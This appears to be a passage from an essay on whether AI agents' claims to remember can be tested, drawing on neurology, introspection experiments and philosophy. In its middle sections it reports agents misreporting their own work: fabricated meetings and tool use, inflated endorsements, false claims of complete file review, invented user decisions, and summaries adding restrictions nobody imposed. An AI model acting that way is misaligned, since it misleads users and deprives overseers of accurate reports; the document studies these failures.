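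However, the account that took over Leonard's past might be partly right to claim it. Alisch and colleagues suggest that memory may be a second basis of an agent's identity, alongside its persona. If the agent is the whole system, including its store, then swapping the stores moves part of each agent, and the new account might be partly Leonard. Mary's messages did follow the memories to that account. But Leonard's persona stayed behind, and in the main experiment personas had almost as much influence as memories. Behavioral measurements can show how much persona and memory each contribute to what an agent does, but not which account is Leonard.

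Recognizing a past action as its own should also change an agent's behavior somewhat. People usually feel more bound by their own promises than by a stranger's. A tester could give the bookkeeping agent a note that reads "I promised the café 10 percent off" and give a second copy one that reads "The previous agent promised the café 10 percent off." If both honor the discount, they may just be following company policy. If only the first does, the agent distinguishes its own promises from other agents', but it relies on the pronoun and would treat a first-person promise that somebody else had written into its notes the same way.

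## Whether reports of remembering are accurate or confabulated

If the café asks for its discount, the bookkeeping agent may reply that it remembers promising the discount. Such a report could be false, even though it looks like the most direct behavioral evidence of memory. People sometimes give detailed, sincere accounts of things they never did, and language agents produce such accounts too.

### Confabulation in patients and healthy people

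In neurology, confabulation means reporting false memories without meaning to deceive. It can follow a burst aneurysm near the front of the brain, and it is typical of Korsakoff's syndrome, a memory disorder linked to heavy drinking and a lack of thiamine. A patient who has spent weeks in the hospital may say that he was at the office yesterday. The story is usually coherent and often draws on real events from another time, and the patient tends to maintain it when contradicted. Some patients act on their stories. Others confabulate only when someone asks them a question, and Korsakoff patients do so mainly when the question is about an event or the right answer would be "I don't know."

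A confabulated account can also be true by luck. On most days, Jon's "I always take the lift" would have led him to the right answer, but he would still have based it on habit rather than on what happened that morning. "Confabulated" therefore also covers accounts that don't depend on what they describe, whether or not they are correct.

Healthy people do something similar when they explain their own choices. In a 1977 review, Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson described shoppers who were asked to pick the best of four identical pairs of nylon stockings. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and nearly everyone denied that it could have mattered. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people often work out a plausible reason for what they did, much as an onlooker would, rather than observing the actual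 reason.

In 2005, Petter Johansson and colleagues showed people pairs of photographs and asked which face was more attractive. Sometimes the researchers used sleight of hand to swap in the rejected photograph, then asked people why they had chosen it. People noticed only about 13 percent of the swaps at the time. Many then explained the choice, and some gave reasons that could apply only to the rejected face, such as the woman's earrings. This "choice blindness" is the closer parallel to an agent's report, because these people sincerely explained something they hadn't done, as Claude did when it made up a reason for a word that Lindsey had inserted into its answer.

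### Three questions about one sentence

"I remember sending the March invoice" raises three questions that are easy to run together:

1. Did the event happen?
2. Did the report depend on a record of the event?
3. Does "remember" describe how the agent produced the answer?

A tester can answer the first question by checking the mail server's records. To answer the second, the tester has to intervene, for example by editing the note to say April 3. If the agent then gives April 3 as the date, its report depended on the note. The third requires comparing the agent's wording when it has a note with its wording when it is guessing or still has the original exchange in view.

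The answer to the third question can be no even when the first two answers are yes. Suppose the agent sent the invoice, a note about it survived, and the software found the note. The agent then says "I remember" because people usually say that about their own past, and it would say the same after making a good guess. The agent is right about the invoice, but the owner can't tell from its statement where the information came from.

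One could object that "remember" often means only having the information, as when a phone remembers a password. In that sense the third answer is yes, but only because the sentence then means no more than the second.

### Pasts that never happened

Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes an agent that ran a small shop in the company's San Francisco office for about a month. The agent, a copy of Claude Sonnet 3.7 nicknamed Claudius, kept notes because its full history would not fit in the context window. On March 31, 2025, it described a conversation about restocking with Sarah from Andon Labs, Anthropic's partner in the experiment, but no such person existed. When an Andon Labs employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight it claimed to have visited 742 Evergreen Terrace, the address of the fictional family in *The Simpsons*, in person to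 sign a contract.

The next morning Claudius promised to deliver products in person, wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected, it tried to send many emails to Anthropic's security team. Its notes then described a meeting, which also never happened, where security told it that someone had modified it to believe it was human, as an April Fool's joke. Claudius repeated this explanation to employees and went back to normal.

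The invented meeting is the more troublesome case for a tester. Once it was in the notes, any later report of it could depend on that record in the ordinary way. A tester reading the log would see a retrieval followed by a faithful answer, and would discover that the record was fiction only by asking the security team. Anthropic says it doesn't know what triggered the episode. This single case from an early 2025 model shows that such an error can happen, but it can't be used to estimate how often.

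That same spring, Neil Chowdhury and colleagues at Transluce, a research lab, tested a pre-release version of OpenAI's o3. The model often claimed to have run Python code, though it had no tool to do so. When questioned, it once said it had used a 2021 MacBook Pro outside the chat and copied the numbers over. Chowdhury and colleagues suggested a cause that resembles amnesia. The software discarded the model's private reasoning after each turn, so when users asked how it had reached an earlier answer, it could no longer read that reasoning and, like a Korsakoff patient, would have been correct to say "I don't know."

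An agent can give a false account of past events even when its notes include a correct one. Tekofsky's *What Do We Tell the Humans?* describes AI Village, where agents from several companies pursue open-ended goals and keep memory notes. Claude Opus 4.1 had built a tool that checks whether people qualify for benefits, and the charity Heifer International declined to use it. Claude Sonnet 4.5 also received a rejection, but told the other agents that the charity had "validated" the tool. Opus's notes contained both the rejection and Sonnet's claim. Over dozens of emails, Opus went from mentioning the charity's approval to writing that the charity was deploying the tool globally. These were sales emails, so this may be exaggeration more than faulty memory.

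Tekofsky also describes a habit of o3's that looks more like a failure of memory. When it got stuck setting up a Twitter account, it made up a placeholder name and password. Tekofsky suspects that later rewrites of the notes leave out that such details were invented, and found that o3 did this far more than the other agents.

In *Honest Lying*, Dixit, Kamal and Oates (2026) looked for the same process in agents that write a short diagnosis after each failed attempt and read it before the next one. They examined old logs of GPT-3.5 doing household tasks in a text simulation. In 16 of the 50 tasks that required any diagnosis, at least half of the later diagnoses were near copies of earlier ones. None of the 121 diagnoses for these 16 tasks named the right object. In one, the task was to cool a mug and put it in a coffee machine, but all 14 diagnoses were about a tomato and a microwave.

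There is little evidence that these false notes did harm. When Dixit and colleagues reran the 16 tasks without any memory, the agent failed 14 and solved the other two on the first attempt, though these had previously taken seven and eight attempts. The original agents needed an average of 7.6 attempts to solve the 16 tasks, according to the same paper. It is odd that they solved them at all if they were looking for the wrong object. Perhaps they ignored their notes and followed the task description, which appeared at every attempt, or perhaps the old logs and the task files don't match. The newer GPT-4o mini always named the right object.

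### How often agents misreport their own work

The best recent measurement comes from Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*. They asked twelve models to review sets of files, such as a payment service's code or a collection of proofs, and to report how they had done so. All the files fit in each model's context window. A file counted as read if even one line found only in that file had reached the model or one of its helper agents.

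The agents missed at least one file in 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs. In 80.4 percent of those incomplete runs, the final report was misleading, because it either claimed a complete review or didn't mention the gap:

| Model | Runs that covered every file | Incomplete runs that claimed full coverage | Incomplete runs that didn't mention the gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47.0% | 73.6% | 1.9% |
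| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41.0% | 57.6% | 37.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39.0% | 59.0% | 0% |
| Grok 4.6 | 18.0% | 9.8% | 65.9% |
| All twelve models | 32.1% | 52.8% | 27.5% |

These errors can't come from a lost record, because the list of files the agent had opened was in its transcript. To report accurately, though, the agent had to notice that a file it never opened was missing from that list. It is also unclear whether these reports are confabulations. Smyth and colleagues deliberately define overclaiming without reference to intent, and they cite evidence that training can reward models for appearing to succeed. A false report that an agent gives because it is rewarded is closer to a lie than to a confabulation.

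The problem looks less alarming in ordinary use. Transluce's *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* found severe overselling in 1.8 percent of 4,788 sessions from a public dataset and in 0.1 percent of 3,627 sessions of its own. Transluce's figures count only severe cases and include sessions in which the agent finished the job, so they aren't comparable with those of Smyth and colleagues. In one severe case, an agent was supposed to interview a user about a software project, but its question tool was broken and returned an empty answer sixteen times. The agent made up a choice for each question and recorded the choices as the user's decisions in a file for other agents to follow.

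Many false reports misstate results more than actions. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69.3 percent of the unfaithful claims overstated what the work had achieved. For example, an agent raised a limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The agent described its own action correctly, but it wrongly inferred that all the results would now appear, when the search page still requested only 100.

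The software that runs an agent sometimes causes it to report actions that never happened. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (2026) examined failed runs of 13 mostly older models and found rates of fabricated tool use from 0 to 42.5 percent. In nearly all the commercial models' runs without a tool call, the model had written a tool request and a final answer in the same output. The software gave priority to the final answer and stopped before running the tool, so the agent reported a result it had only predicted. Qwen2.5-14B called tools in 61 percent of runs with this software and 93.5 percent with another interface.

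An agent's false report matters most for later memory when the agent writes it to itself. Coding agents summarize their work when the context window fills up, then read the summary as their own notes in the next session. *When Do Summaries Become Instructions?* (2026) counted summaries containing rules that the record contradicted. Between 1.2 and 2.4 percent stated a restriction nobody had imposed, and 0.1 to 1.3 percent stated a permission nobody had given. These are probably underestimates, because the researchers checked only summaries that an automatic filter had flagged. The rates are low, but an agent that follows such a rule in a later session cannot tell from the summary alone that the rule was invented.

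### Four criteria for a grounded report

All of these studies compare reports with outside records. That can establish whether a report is accurate, but not whether it reflects anything inside the model. Lindsey proposes four criteria for a report that does:

- Accuracy: the description of the internal state is correct.
- Grounding: the description depends causally on that state, so that it would change if the state were different.
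- Internality: the influence runs inside the model, not through text the model has already written.
- Metacognitive representation: the model internally registers the fact about its own state before or while it reports it, and doesn't merely put the state into words.

Suppose the bookkeeping agent says, "I found this in my notes." The statement is accurate if the agent did find it there, and grounded if the agent would have said something else without the note. But if the agent infers the source from its own earlier request to open the file, the statement fails the third criterion, because anyone with the transcript could make the same inference.

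The fourth criterion excludes a subtler case. If someone stimulates a model so that it tends to say "love" and then asks what it is thinking about, it may answer "I am thinking about love." The first four words are a natural way to begin an answer, and the stimulation leads to the last. The model may not have registered anything about its own state until it completes the sentence.

Lindsey told Claude models that he might inject a thought, then added the pattern for one of 50 words to their internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything. He planted "bread" the same way in the inserted-word experiment. A model succeeded if it reported an injected thought before mentioning the word and then identified the word correctly.

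Claude Opus 4.1 succeeded in about 20 percent of trials at the best strength and location. In 100 trials without an injection, it never claimed to detect one. The injections didn't make it say yes more often to unrelated questions, so a general tendency to agree can't explain the result. It detected random patterns less often, in 9 of 100 trials, even at a higher strength.

The model still usually failed to detect the injected thought. After Lindsey injected "ocean," one reply denied any injected thought and added that the ocean "remains calm and undisturbed." Successful reports also contained details that nobody could check, such as that the thought felt overly intense. Lindsey warns that the model may have made these up, so a single answer can combine a grounded detection with confabulated details. The experiment provides only indirect evidence for the fourth criterion. To answer whether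 it notices something unexpected, the model should need an extra step beyond saying the word, but Lindsey did not identify the representation that would perform this step.

### Detecting a change or knowing one's own state

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that the model may detect only that something is unusual. In Lindsey's trials, "someone altered my internal activity" and "my current state is odd" were true on exactly the same occasions, so correct answers can't show which one the model detected.

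Singh and colleagues therefore added a condition in which they used the prompt to push the model toward a concept, without directly altering its internal activity. Four open models often reported an injection in this condition too, even when explicitly instructed to tell the two apart. They couldn't run the test on the Claude models, which might do better. They also point out that even a perfect score wouldn't show that a model knows its own states, because a simple rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would be accurate and grounded without such knowledge.

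Their other objection, which bears more directly on memory, concerns studies that asked models to predict labels researchers had derived from the models' own internal activity. In one study, the label reflected how strongly a model favored what it had learned in training over a contradictory passage. Llama 3 70B predicted one set of these labels with 46 percent accuracy, while a simple classifier that saw only encodings of two names from the question, before the model had processed them, reached 50 percent. Success therefore didn't require access to the model's internal activity. A report of remembering has the same weakness whenever the relevant note is in the context window, because an observer can predict "I remember" by reading the note.

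Zou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection*, made the detection task harder. They marked ten positions in a text, injected a concept at one of them or at none, and asked the model which position they had altered. They scored only the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use its own reply as a clue. Guessing among the ten positions would be right 10 percent of the time:

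| Model | Correct position when altered | Correct "none" when unaltered |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B | 54.5% | 89.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 44.3% | 62.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 65.9% | 87.8% |

Zou and colleagues then traced the answers to two small groups of attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between positions in the text. "Gate" heads influence whether the model reports a change at all, and one or two "router" heads help select the position it reports. When the researchers combined gate activity from an injection at one position with router activity from an injection at another, the model usually reported the position that the router activity came from. When they reset the gate heads to their normal activity, the model reported fewer changes, even though the router heads still carried information about the position.

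This is good evidence that the reports are grounded and internal, and that the models have more than a vague signal that something is wrong. Putting the concept's word at a position without injecting anything didn't produce the effect. That partly answers Singh and colleagues, though a single word is a much weaker influence than a prompt built to mislead. Zou and colleagues also kept only the 300 concepts that the models located best in a preliminary run, which favored success. When the labels were shuffled digits, Llama correctly answered "none" only 13 percent of the time.

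The two groups disagree partly about the definition of introspective access. Zou and colleagues count detecting an internal anomaly as introspective access if it meets Lindsey's criteria, while Singh and colleagues require a separate process that represents the model's states as its own. Locating a disturbance does not by itself meet Singh and colleagues' standard.

### When the question changes the state

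Even a model with access to its internal states might report a state from the wrong moment. Martorell and Bianchi (2026), in *Don't Ask*, asked eight models with 1 to 27 billion parameters to rate, from 0 to 9, how happy, interested, focused or impulsive they were. They compared the ratings with probe measurements of the same four states, taken from the models' internal activity before and after the question.

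Martorell and Bianchi found that the rating question shifted the probe scores by a median of 3.1 standard deviations compared with continuing the conversation without it. A neutral question about the length of the previous reply shifted them just as much. In cases where probe scores and ratings had a clear positive relationship, the scores explained 2.0 percent of the variation in the ratings when measured before the question and 13.6 percent when measured afterward. Over ten turns, the ratings of happiness, interest and focus rose while the corresponding probe scores fell.

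Results with the neutral question suggest that much of the shift occurs because any new message gives the model something else to process, so saying that the question destroys a mood would overstate its effect. The ratings were at least partly tied to the model's internal activity. When Martorell and Bianchi pushed that activity along a probe's direction, the rating changed as expected in 25 of 32 combinations of model and state.

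The effect of asking an agent about its memory depends on what the report is supposed to describe. Asking about the April 2 invoice doesn't alter the note, so the agent can still get the date right, but asking whether the answer "came back" to it may change the activity the question is about. The agent's confidence isn't a safe substitute, because Llama 3.3's confidence ratings were misleading in the source test by Ranjan and colleagues.

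### A shared cause for report and behavior

Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, tested grounding by asking whether a report and the behavior it describes use the same parts of the model. They trained models to choose between products on behalf of invented characters, such as a Gregor Samsa who wants a washing machine. Each character had random hidden preferences about five features, for instance noise and price. The model scored a product x as follows:

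U(x) = Σ pᵢ (xᵢ − minᵢ) / (maxᵢ − minᵢ)

Here pᵢ is the weight the character gives to feature i, and the fraction rescales the feature to between 0 and 1. The training data included choices but not the weights. Atkinson and colleagues asked the model to state the weights in a separate conversation, so it couldn't infer them from its earlier choices.

A model with 32 billion parameters learned to choose well long before it could accurately report the basis for its choices. Early in training, its choices had a correlation of 0.82 with the intended preferences, but the weights it said it used hardly matched its choices (a correlation of 0.25). Later, the correlations were 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report anything.

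Atkinson and colleagues then built 32 pairs of models that made similar choices but differed in how accurately they reported them. For each model, they estimated how much every trained component contributed to choosing (a list of numbers, d) and to reporting (another list, r), and compared the lists:

similarity = (d · r) / (‖d‖ ‖r‖)

A value of 1 means that the two tasks rely on the components in the same proportions, and 0 means no overall relationship. The average was 0.34 for accurate reporters and 0.08 for inaccurate ones. In accurate reporters, both tasks depended most on layer 38. In inaccurate reporters, reporting still depended most on layer 38, but choosing depended most on layer 49.

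This test is promising because it doesn't require anyone to know whether the report is true. However, the models that reported accurately all came from the later stage of the same training run, and the inaccurate ones all came from the earlier stage. The test may therefore partly detect the stage of training, and it needs to work on models with unrelated training histories.

### Which of these results concern memory

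The detection experiments concerned disturbances a moment earlier, and Martorell and Bianchi's ratings mostly concerned a model's present state. Atkinson and colleagues did study preferences that a model had retained from training. But the model reported what it had learned rather than the occasion on which it learned it, which is closer to semantic memory than to remembering an event.

*Knowing Without Naming* (2026) tested a report about memory directly. When people say that a word is on the tip of their tongue, they mean that they know it but can't retrieve it. The study used words that models failed to produce and separated those they could still recognize from those they couldn't. It then compared how often the models claimed a tip-of-the-tongue state in each group:

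odds ratio = (a / b) / (c / d)

The score compares how often the models claimed the state for words they could recognize and for words they could not. An accurate reporter would score well above 1. When the question came right after a failed attempt, the models scored 1.06, with a 95 percent interval from 0.75 to 1.50. Llama 70B claimed the state for 78 percent of the words it could recognize, but that figure is evidence of accuracy only if the rate was lower for words it could not recognize. This test also concerns semantic memory, but it is a clear example of claims of remembering that did not track what a model could remember.

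A report on a model's own past processing comes closer to autobiographical memory. Geiping (2026), in *A Sense of Proprioception in Language Models*, trained models to answer questions about what had happened inside them at an earlier word in the conversation. Some models send each word through a few of many specialized subnetworks, called experts, and a typical question was which expert had ranked highest for the word "cat" in a certain layer. With 256 experts, a guess would almost never be right, and the answer can be checked against the software's records. Geiping found that models can learn to answer such questions, but a second copy of the model given the same conversation could probably answer them just as well.

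The studies of overclaiming concern an agent's own actions, but they test only whether the reported event happened. None of these experiments tests an agent after its session has ended, varying whether its answer comes from a note, general knowledge or nothing, to see whether it stops saying "I remember" when it should. They also don't test whether an agent's statement that it remembers a promise shares a cause with its decision to keep that promise.

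## What behavior alone can show, and which experiments would add to it

A skeptic could object that running the missing experiments would be a waste of time, because no memory test could show that an agent remembers. The argument goes like this:

1. A memory test scores answers to questions about the past.
2. A system that reads records of the past, and has learned from human writing how people talk about memory, can give the same answers as a system that remembers.
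3. If two systems give the same answers, they get the same score.
4. Therefore, passing a memory test doesn't separate remembering from looking things up.

Few people would dispute the claims about scoring. A tester can also measure errors, hesitation and later choices, but a system that only looks things up could in principle match one that remembers on those too. People disagree about whether such a system could do so in practice, and whether a test has to rule this out completely to be useful.

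### A machine with every answer on tape

The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), made a similar argument about intelligence. His target was the Turing Test, in which a judge exchanges typed messages with a person and a machine and tries to tell which is which. Block imagined programmers listing every possible hour-long typed conversation in which one side always replies sensibly, and storing the list on tape. When the judge types a sentence, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and types the next line. At each later turn, it finds one that matches the whole exchange so far and again types the next line.

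Block's machine, which takes its replies from a tape that programmers wrote in advance, would pass any one-hour test, but he says it "has the intelligence of a toaster." He concludes that whether behavior is intelligent depends partly on the processing behind it. If the programmers wrote the replies as his Aunt Bertha would give them, the machine could also talk about her childhood, but nobody would say that the tape remembers it.

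One objection is that the machine couldn't exist. Block considers an estimate that an hour's conversation has about 100 sentences, each with 10¹⁵ meaningful possibilities. That makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. Block replies that the machine only has to be logically possible, because he is attacking a claim about what intelligence is.

The computer scientist Stuart Shieber calls memorization the best argument against behavioral tests in *In support of behavioral tests of intelligence* (2015), but he thinks physical limits answer it. In *There Can Be No Turing-Test-Passing Memorizing Machines* (2014), he uses the age of the universe to estimate how long a test a memorizing machine could pass, then shortens the estimate to account for the time communication takes. A longer test would rule out memorization in practice. This is a good reply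 if we are asking about machines that could actually exist.

Block's imaginary machine, which converses by looking up stored replies, would need too much storage to build. That objection doesn't apply to memory, because a record of a single past takes very little storage. An agent with fifty interactions a day has 18,250 in a year, and at 200 words each, the full log would take up about 20 megabytes. A language model can use that log to answer questions however the tester words them. Ordinary products can do this, so a skeptic about memory doesn't need an imaginary example.

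That product is less stupid than Block's tape machine. Block objects that his machine's processing is extremely simple, and he allows that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems could be intelligent in its own right. Another of his examples is closer to an agent with a borrowed log. Jones plays two chess grandmasters at once and copies each one's moves against the other. His moves are brilliant, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. Similarly, an agent that describes April 2 from another agent's log may phrase its answers cleverly, but it is describing the other agent's past.

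Hanoch Ben-Yami argues in *Behaviorism and psychologism* that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behavior, not its internal processes. Similarly, an agent that only looks things up may behave differently from one that remembers when a question goes beyond its log. But a test won't necessarily reveal a difference, since the log might contain everything the tester asks about.

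### Why behavior is good evidence in people

When a friend describes last summer's trip in detail, we conclude that she remembers it, even though we can't see her memory traces. It may seem unfair to ask more of an agent. We might extend the same trust to strangers very unlike us. In *AI Mimics and AI Children*, Schwitzgebel imagines aliens who land, ask for our leader and trade technology for molybdenum. He suggests that only a few philosophers would wonder whether the aliens really had thoughts and experiences.

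This reply works against a skeptic who thinks behavior is never evidence of memory. A test can be useful without being conclusive. *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes the philosopher James Moor, who treats the Turing Test as an inductive test. Passing is good evidence of intelligence, but later evidence, such as the discovery that the machine was using a lookup table, can overturn that conclusion.

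But behavior is good evidence of memory in people partly because we know they usually aren't reading from notes. If we learned that someone was reading the friend's diary to her through an earpiece, her detailed answers would no longer be good evidence that she remembered the trip. We know from the start that a language agent is given stored records in a similar way, so its detailed answers aren't good evidence of memory either.

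### Learning how people talk about memory

Human writing gives an agent a second advantage. A system trained on human data can imitate behavior that people find convincing, without any intention to deceive. The philosophers Kristin Andrews and Jonathan Birch call this the "gaming problem" in an essay on sentience, the capacity to feel, republished by York University's news site, YFile (2023). Once a system can imitate a behavior, that behavior is no longer evidence that it feels.

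One of Andrews and Birch's examples is a robotic patient that helps doctors learn how hard to press during an examination. It registers pressure and converts it into a pained facial expression modeled on human ones. The same expression on a human face would be good evidence of pain. Animals such as crabs and octopuses don't raise this problem of imitation because they haven't learned what persuades us. For AI, Andrews and Birch recommend looking for deep features of a system's design that it can't imitate, though they think we can't tell from current theories of consciousness which features matter.

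Mimicry undermines evidence about the experience of remembering, but not evidence that an agent has accurate, unguessable information about an event. A model can learn from novels and memoirs to say that the invoice "came back to me when I saw the café's name". It can also learn to hesitate, to be surer of the gist than of the details, and perhaps to make typical human errors. But it can't learn from its training text which error message the mail server returned on April 2.

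An agent's denial that it remembers is no more trustworthy than a claim that it does. *Who Put the I in AI?* (2026) tracked how models describe their own minds at different stages of training. The standard denial was almost absent from the large body of text they first learned from, but common in the small set of example dialogues used later. An agent that says it merely processes text and doesn't truly remember may have learned to say so the same way another agent learned to say "I remember."

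In Scientific American's *Is Anyone Home?*, Susan Schneider and Edwin Turner propose a way to test for consciousness without being misled by mimicry. In their AI Consciousness Test, researchers keep a system from learning about consciousness and then ask it increasingly difficult questions. An easy question is whether it thinks of itself as anything more than its physical self. A harder one might involve two minds swapping bodies. At the hardest level, researchers look for ideas about consciousness that the system invents by itself. Schneider and Turner consider a pass sufficient evidence of consciousness, but they don't count a failure as evidence against it, since infants and animals would fail too.

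*Susan Schneider's Proposed Tests for AI Consciousness* (Udell and Schwitzgebel) raises two problems with testing for consciousness by questioning a system. The system has to know enough language to understand a question about surviving the deletion of its program, but not enough to work out the expected answer. The test also has an "audience problem", because anyone who worries that a machine could act conscious without the right internal structure should still worry when a machine passes, and anyone without that worry doesn't need the test.

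Removing the relevant text is also hard. One commenter on the LessWrong discussion *Pretraining an LLM without mentions of consciousness* had trained models with about 3 billion parameters for such a project and found it "quite difficult" to make the filters catch everything. Filtering out memory would be harder still, because almost everybody writes about what they did yesterday, while far fewer people write about consciousness. The filtering would also deal only with mimicry, since an agent that had never read a memoir could still look up April 2 in its notes.

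### Two agents that no test can separate

In one case, behavior can't provide any evidence at all. Suppose agent A sent the March invoice, and agent B is a copy that didn't. They have the same weights, θ, and receive the same text, x, including the same retrieved records. Let s be anything else they keep or can consult, such as stored internal states or searchable files, and suppose that this is the same for both as well. A tester asks questions q₁, q₂ and so on, and gets answers y₁, y₂ and so on. The probability of a particular series of answers is:

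P(y₁, …, yₙ) = Πₖ P(yₖ | θ, x, s, q₁, y₁, …, qₖ)

Everything that determines the first answer is the same for A and B, so each possible first answer has the same probability for both. If they give the same first answer, the text before the second question is also the same, and so is the probability of each possible second answer. The same holds for every later question. Multiplying these probabilities shows that every possible interview is as likely with A as with B, even if the tester chooses each question in light of the earlier answers.

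A test is a rule that turns an interview into a verdict. Let v be the probability that the rule gives the verdict "this agent sent the invoice." Because every interview is equally likely with A and B, v is the same for both. If the tester meets A half the time and B half the time, the probability of a correct verdict is:

½v + ½(1 − v) = ½

The tester can do no better than chance, however many questions the test includes. Observing the agent's actions doesn't help either, because its requests to use tools are also outputs of the model, and the proof covers them as long as the tools return the same results. In practice, rounding on different computers can change the probabilities slightly, but those differences come from the hardware rather than the agent's past.

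The proof doesn't show that agents can't remember, because a perfect duplicate of a person would also pass every test. But nobody can duplicate a person, whereas copying an agent takes a file transfer, and companies run many copies of the same model at once.

The proof's implications depend on which of the four claims about remembering a test is meant to support. If the claim is only that an agent has accurate content, the proof doesn't undermine behavioral tests, because A and B both have accurate content and a test that passes both is correct.

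It is a stronger objection to the claim that an agent knows its source. When asked whether they sent the invoice, A should say yes and B should say no. Because both have the same text, they say yes with the same probability p. A is then right with probability p and B with probability 1 − p, so their average accuracy is 50 percent. Telling each agent its name and naming the sender in the note would help, but the agents would no longer have the same text, and the test would measure whether they can read a label. In everyday use, an agent that says it performed the actions in its log will usually be right, because most logs haven't been copied from another agent.

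The causal condition concerns what happened before the test. If the store counts as part of the agent, A may meet the condition but B doesn't, even though they give the same answers. A tester can settle this by checking who wrote the note and whether anyone copied it.

Whether A and B differ in autonoetic awareness depends on what produces it. If it depends only on what a system is doing now, A and B both have it or both lack it. Oliver Sacks vividly remembered a bomb he had only read about, which suggests that people can have this awareness without the right history. If history matters as well, A might have it while B lacks it, but nothing either of them said could reveal the difference.

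### When more than text survives

The proof no longer applies if A keeps something that B doesn't get. Suppose the software saves A's key-value cache from the session of April 2. B could rebuild the cache from the full text, so the saved copy matters only when it preserves something the text has lost. For example, the software might delete A's private reasoning but keep the cache entries for the words that followed it, which the model computed with that reasoning in its context. A might then answer questions about the reasoning better than B could. If somebody copied the cache to B, no test could tell the two agents apart, and B would have something closer to a quasi-memory than to a diary.

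Agents that update their weights are a more important exception. If A trains on its own past runs, it may be able to give an invoice number even after someone deletes every record of it. That would be strong evidence of a trace in its weights. But training is also a computation on recorded data:

θ′ = Train(θ, D, r)

Here D is the data, including any rewards, and r covers random choices such as the order of the examples. If B receives the same D and r, it ends up with the same new weights, θ′. Behavior can therefore show that an agent's weights retain information about an event, but not whether the agent took part in the event or only trained on a transcript of it.

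In *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness*, Hoel (2025) argues that today's language models are too close to other systems that produce the same outputs from the same inputs, and that no non-trivial theory could count those systems as conscious. Hoel concludes that consciousness requires continual learning. The proof about A and B doesn't support so strong a conclusion, since it concerns only whether a tester can tell A from B.

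A trace of an event in the weights may also affect what an agent does even if the agent can't report it. Atkinson and colleagues repeated their experiment on hidden preferences with a 14-billion-parameter model. When they trained all 40 layers, the model chose well but couldn't accurately describe the preferences. When they trained only the first 10, 15 or 20 layers, it still chose well and described them much more accurately. A tester should therefore look at an agent's choices as well as its answers.

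### How much a passed test is worth

Most tests are more informative than an interview with A or B, but many only slightly. Let T be the hypothesis that an agent retains a trace of an event beyond its records, and L the hypothesis that it has only records and general knowledge. By Bayes' rule, a pass multiplies the odds of T against L by the likelihood ratio, P(pass | T) / P(pass | L).

Suppose, using invented numbers, that a tester initially gives T a 20 percent chance of being true, or odds of 1 to 4. An ordinary interview about last month's work might have a pass rate of 0.90 under T and 0.85 under L, because good notes are usually enough to pass. Questions about details missing from every record might have a pass rate of 0.60 under T and 0.05 under L.

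| Result | Likelihood ratio | Probability of T afterward |
|---|---|---|
| Passes the ordinary interview | 0.90 / 0.85 ≈ 1.06 | 21% |
| Fails the ordinary interview | 0.10 / 0.15 ≈ 0.67 | 14% |
| Passes on missing details | 0.60 / 0.05 = 12 | 75% |
| Fails on missing details | 0.40 / 0.95 ≈ 0.42 | 10% |

The questions about missing details are a much more informative test because an agent without a trace would hardly ever pass them, even though an agent that does retain a trace would fail them 40 percent of the time.

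More interviews wouldn't fix the problem. They wouldn't be independent, because the same log could help the agent pass all of them. Even if they were independent, an agent would have to pass 44 in a row to provide as much evidence as a single pass on missing details. An agent that passes 90 percent of the time has about a 1 percent chance of doing that.

For A and B, the likelihood ratio is exactly 1 for every possible result. A good experiment has to do the opposite and find a result that the two hypotheses predict with very different probabilities. These four try to do so:

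| Experiment | Prediction if the agent has only records and general knowledge | Prediction if it also retains a trace |
|---|---|---|
| Edit or delete a record | Answers follow the edit, and drop to guessing after deletion | Some of the original details survive |
| Give the same record to a copy | The copy does equally well | The original does better |
| Ask about details nobody stored | Accuracy stays at chance | Accuracy is above chance |
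| Swap retained internal states | Answers don't change | Answers shift toward the other agent's event |

### Changing the record

The tester changes "April 2" to "April 3" in some notes, leaves others alone, and asks when the agent sent each invoice. The effect of the note is:

D = P(says April 3 | note says April 3) − P(says April 3 | note says April 2)

The answers depend on the note if D is near 1 and come from somewhere else if D is near 0. The dates should be random so that an agent can't guess them from the usual billing schedule.

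The main confound is another copy of the information. An agent that checks its sent-mail folder will answer "April 2" whatever date is in the note, and may appear to have its own memory trace. The tester therefore has to log every search and remove or edit every copy.

A large D also doesn't rule out a trace, because the agent may have one but rely on the note instead, as people often rely on a calendar rather than their own recollection. To check this, the tester can delete the note and ask the agent to choose between April 2 and a date that never appeared. If it chooses April 2 more often than a fresh copy of the agent does, some information about that date has survived outside the note.

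### A copy with the same record

In some animal experiments, one animal's behavior determines when it gets food or a shock, and a second animal, called a yoked control, gets the same food or shock at the same times, whatever it does. For a language agent, the equivalent is a copy that receives the original's record but didn't carry out the task.

Two agents could each complete a different set of tasks and then answer questions about both sets, using records in the same format. Each agent would serve as the other's control, so differences in task difficulty or note quality could not explain why agents answered better about their own tasks. If the weights are fixed and only the records survive, having done the tasks cannot help an agent answer. A persistent advantage would therefore mean that the experiment has a leak, such as a file path that contains an agent's name. The comparison becomes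 informative when the agents also keep a cache or update their weights.

The control must run on the same weights. G. and Lindsey kept the reading model and the chat format fixed and changed only whether the assistant's turns came from that model or from a smaller Qwen model. The model's internal patterns for surprise and entropy were almost unrelated in the two cases. If a different model had carried out the task or rewritten the record, a tester could easily mistake the model's response to unfamiliar text for a lack of memory.

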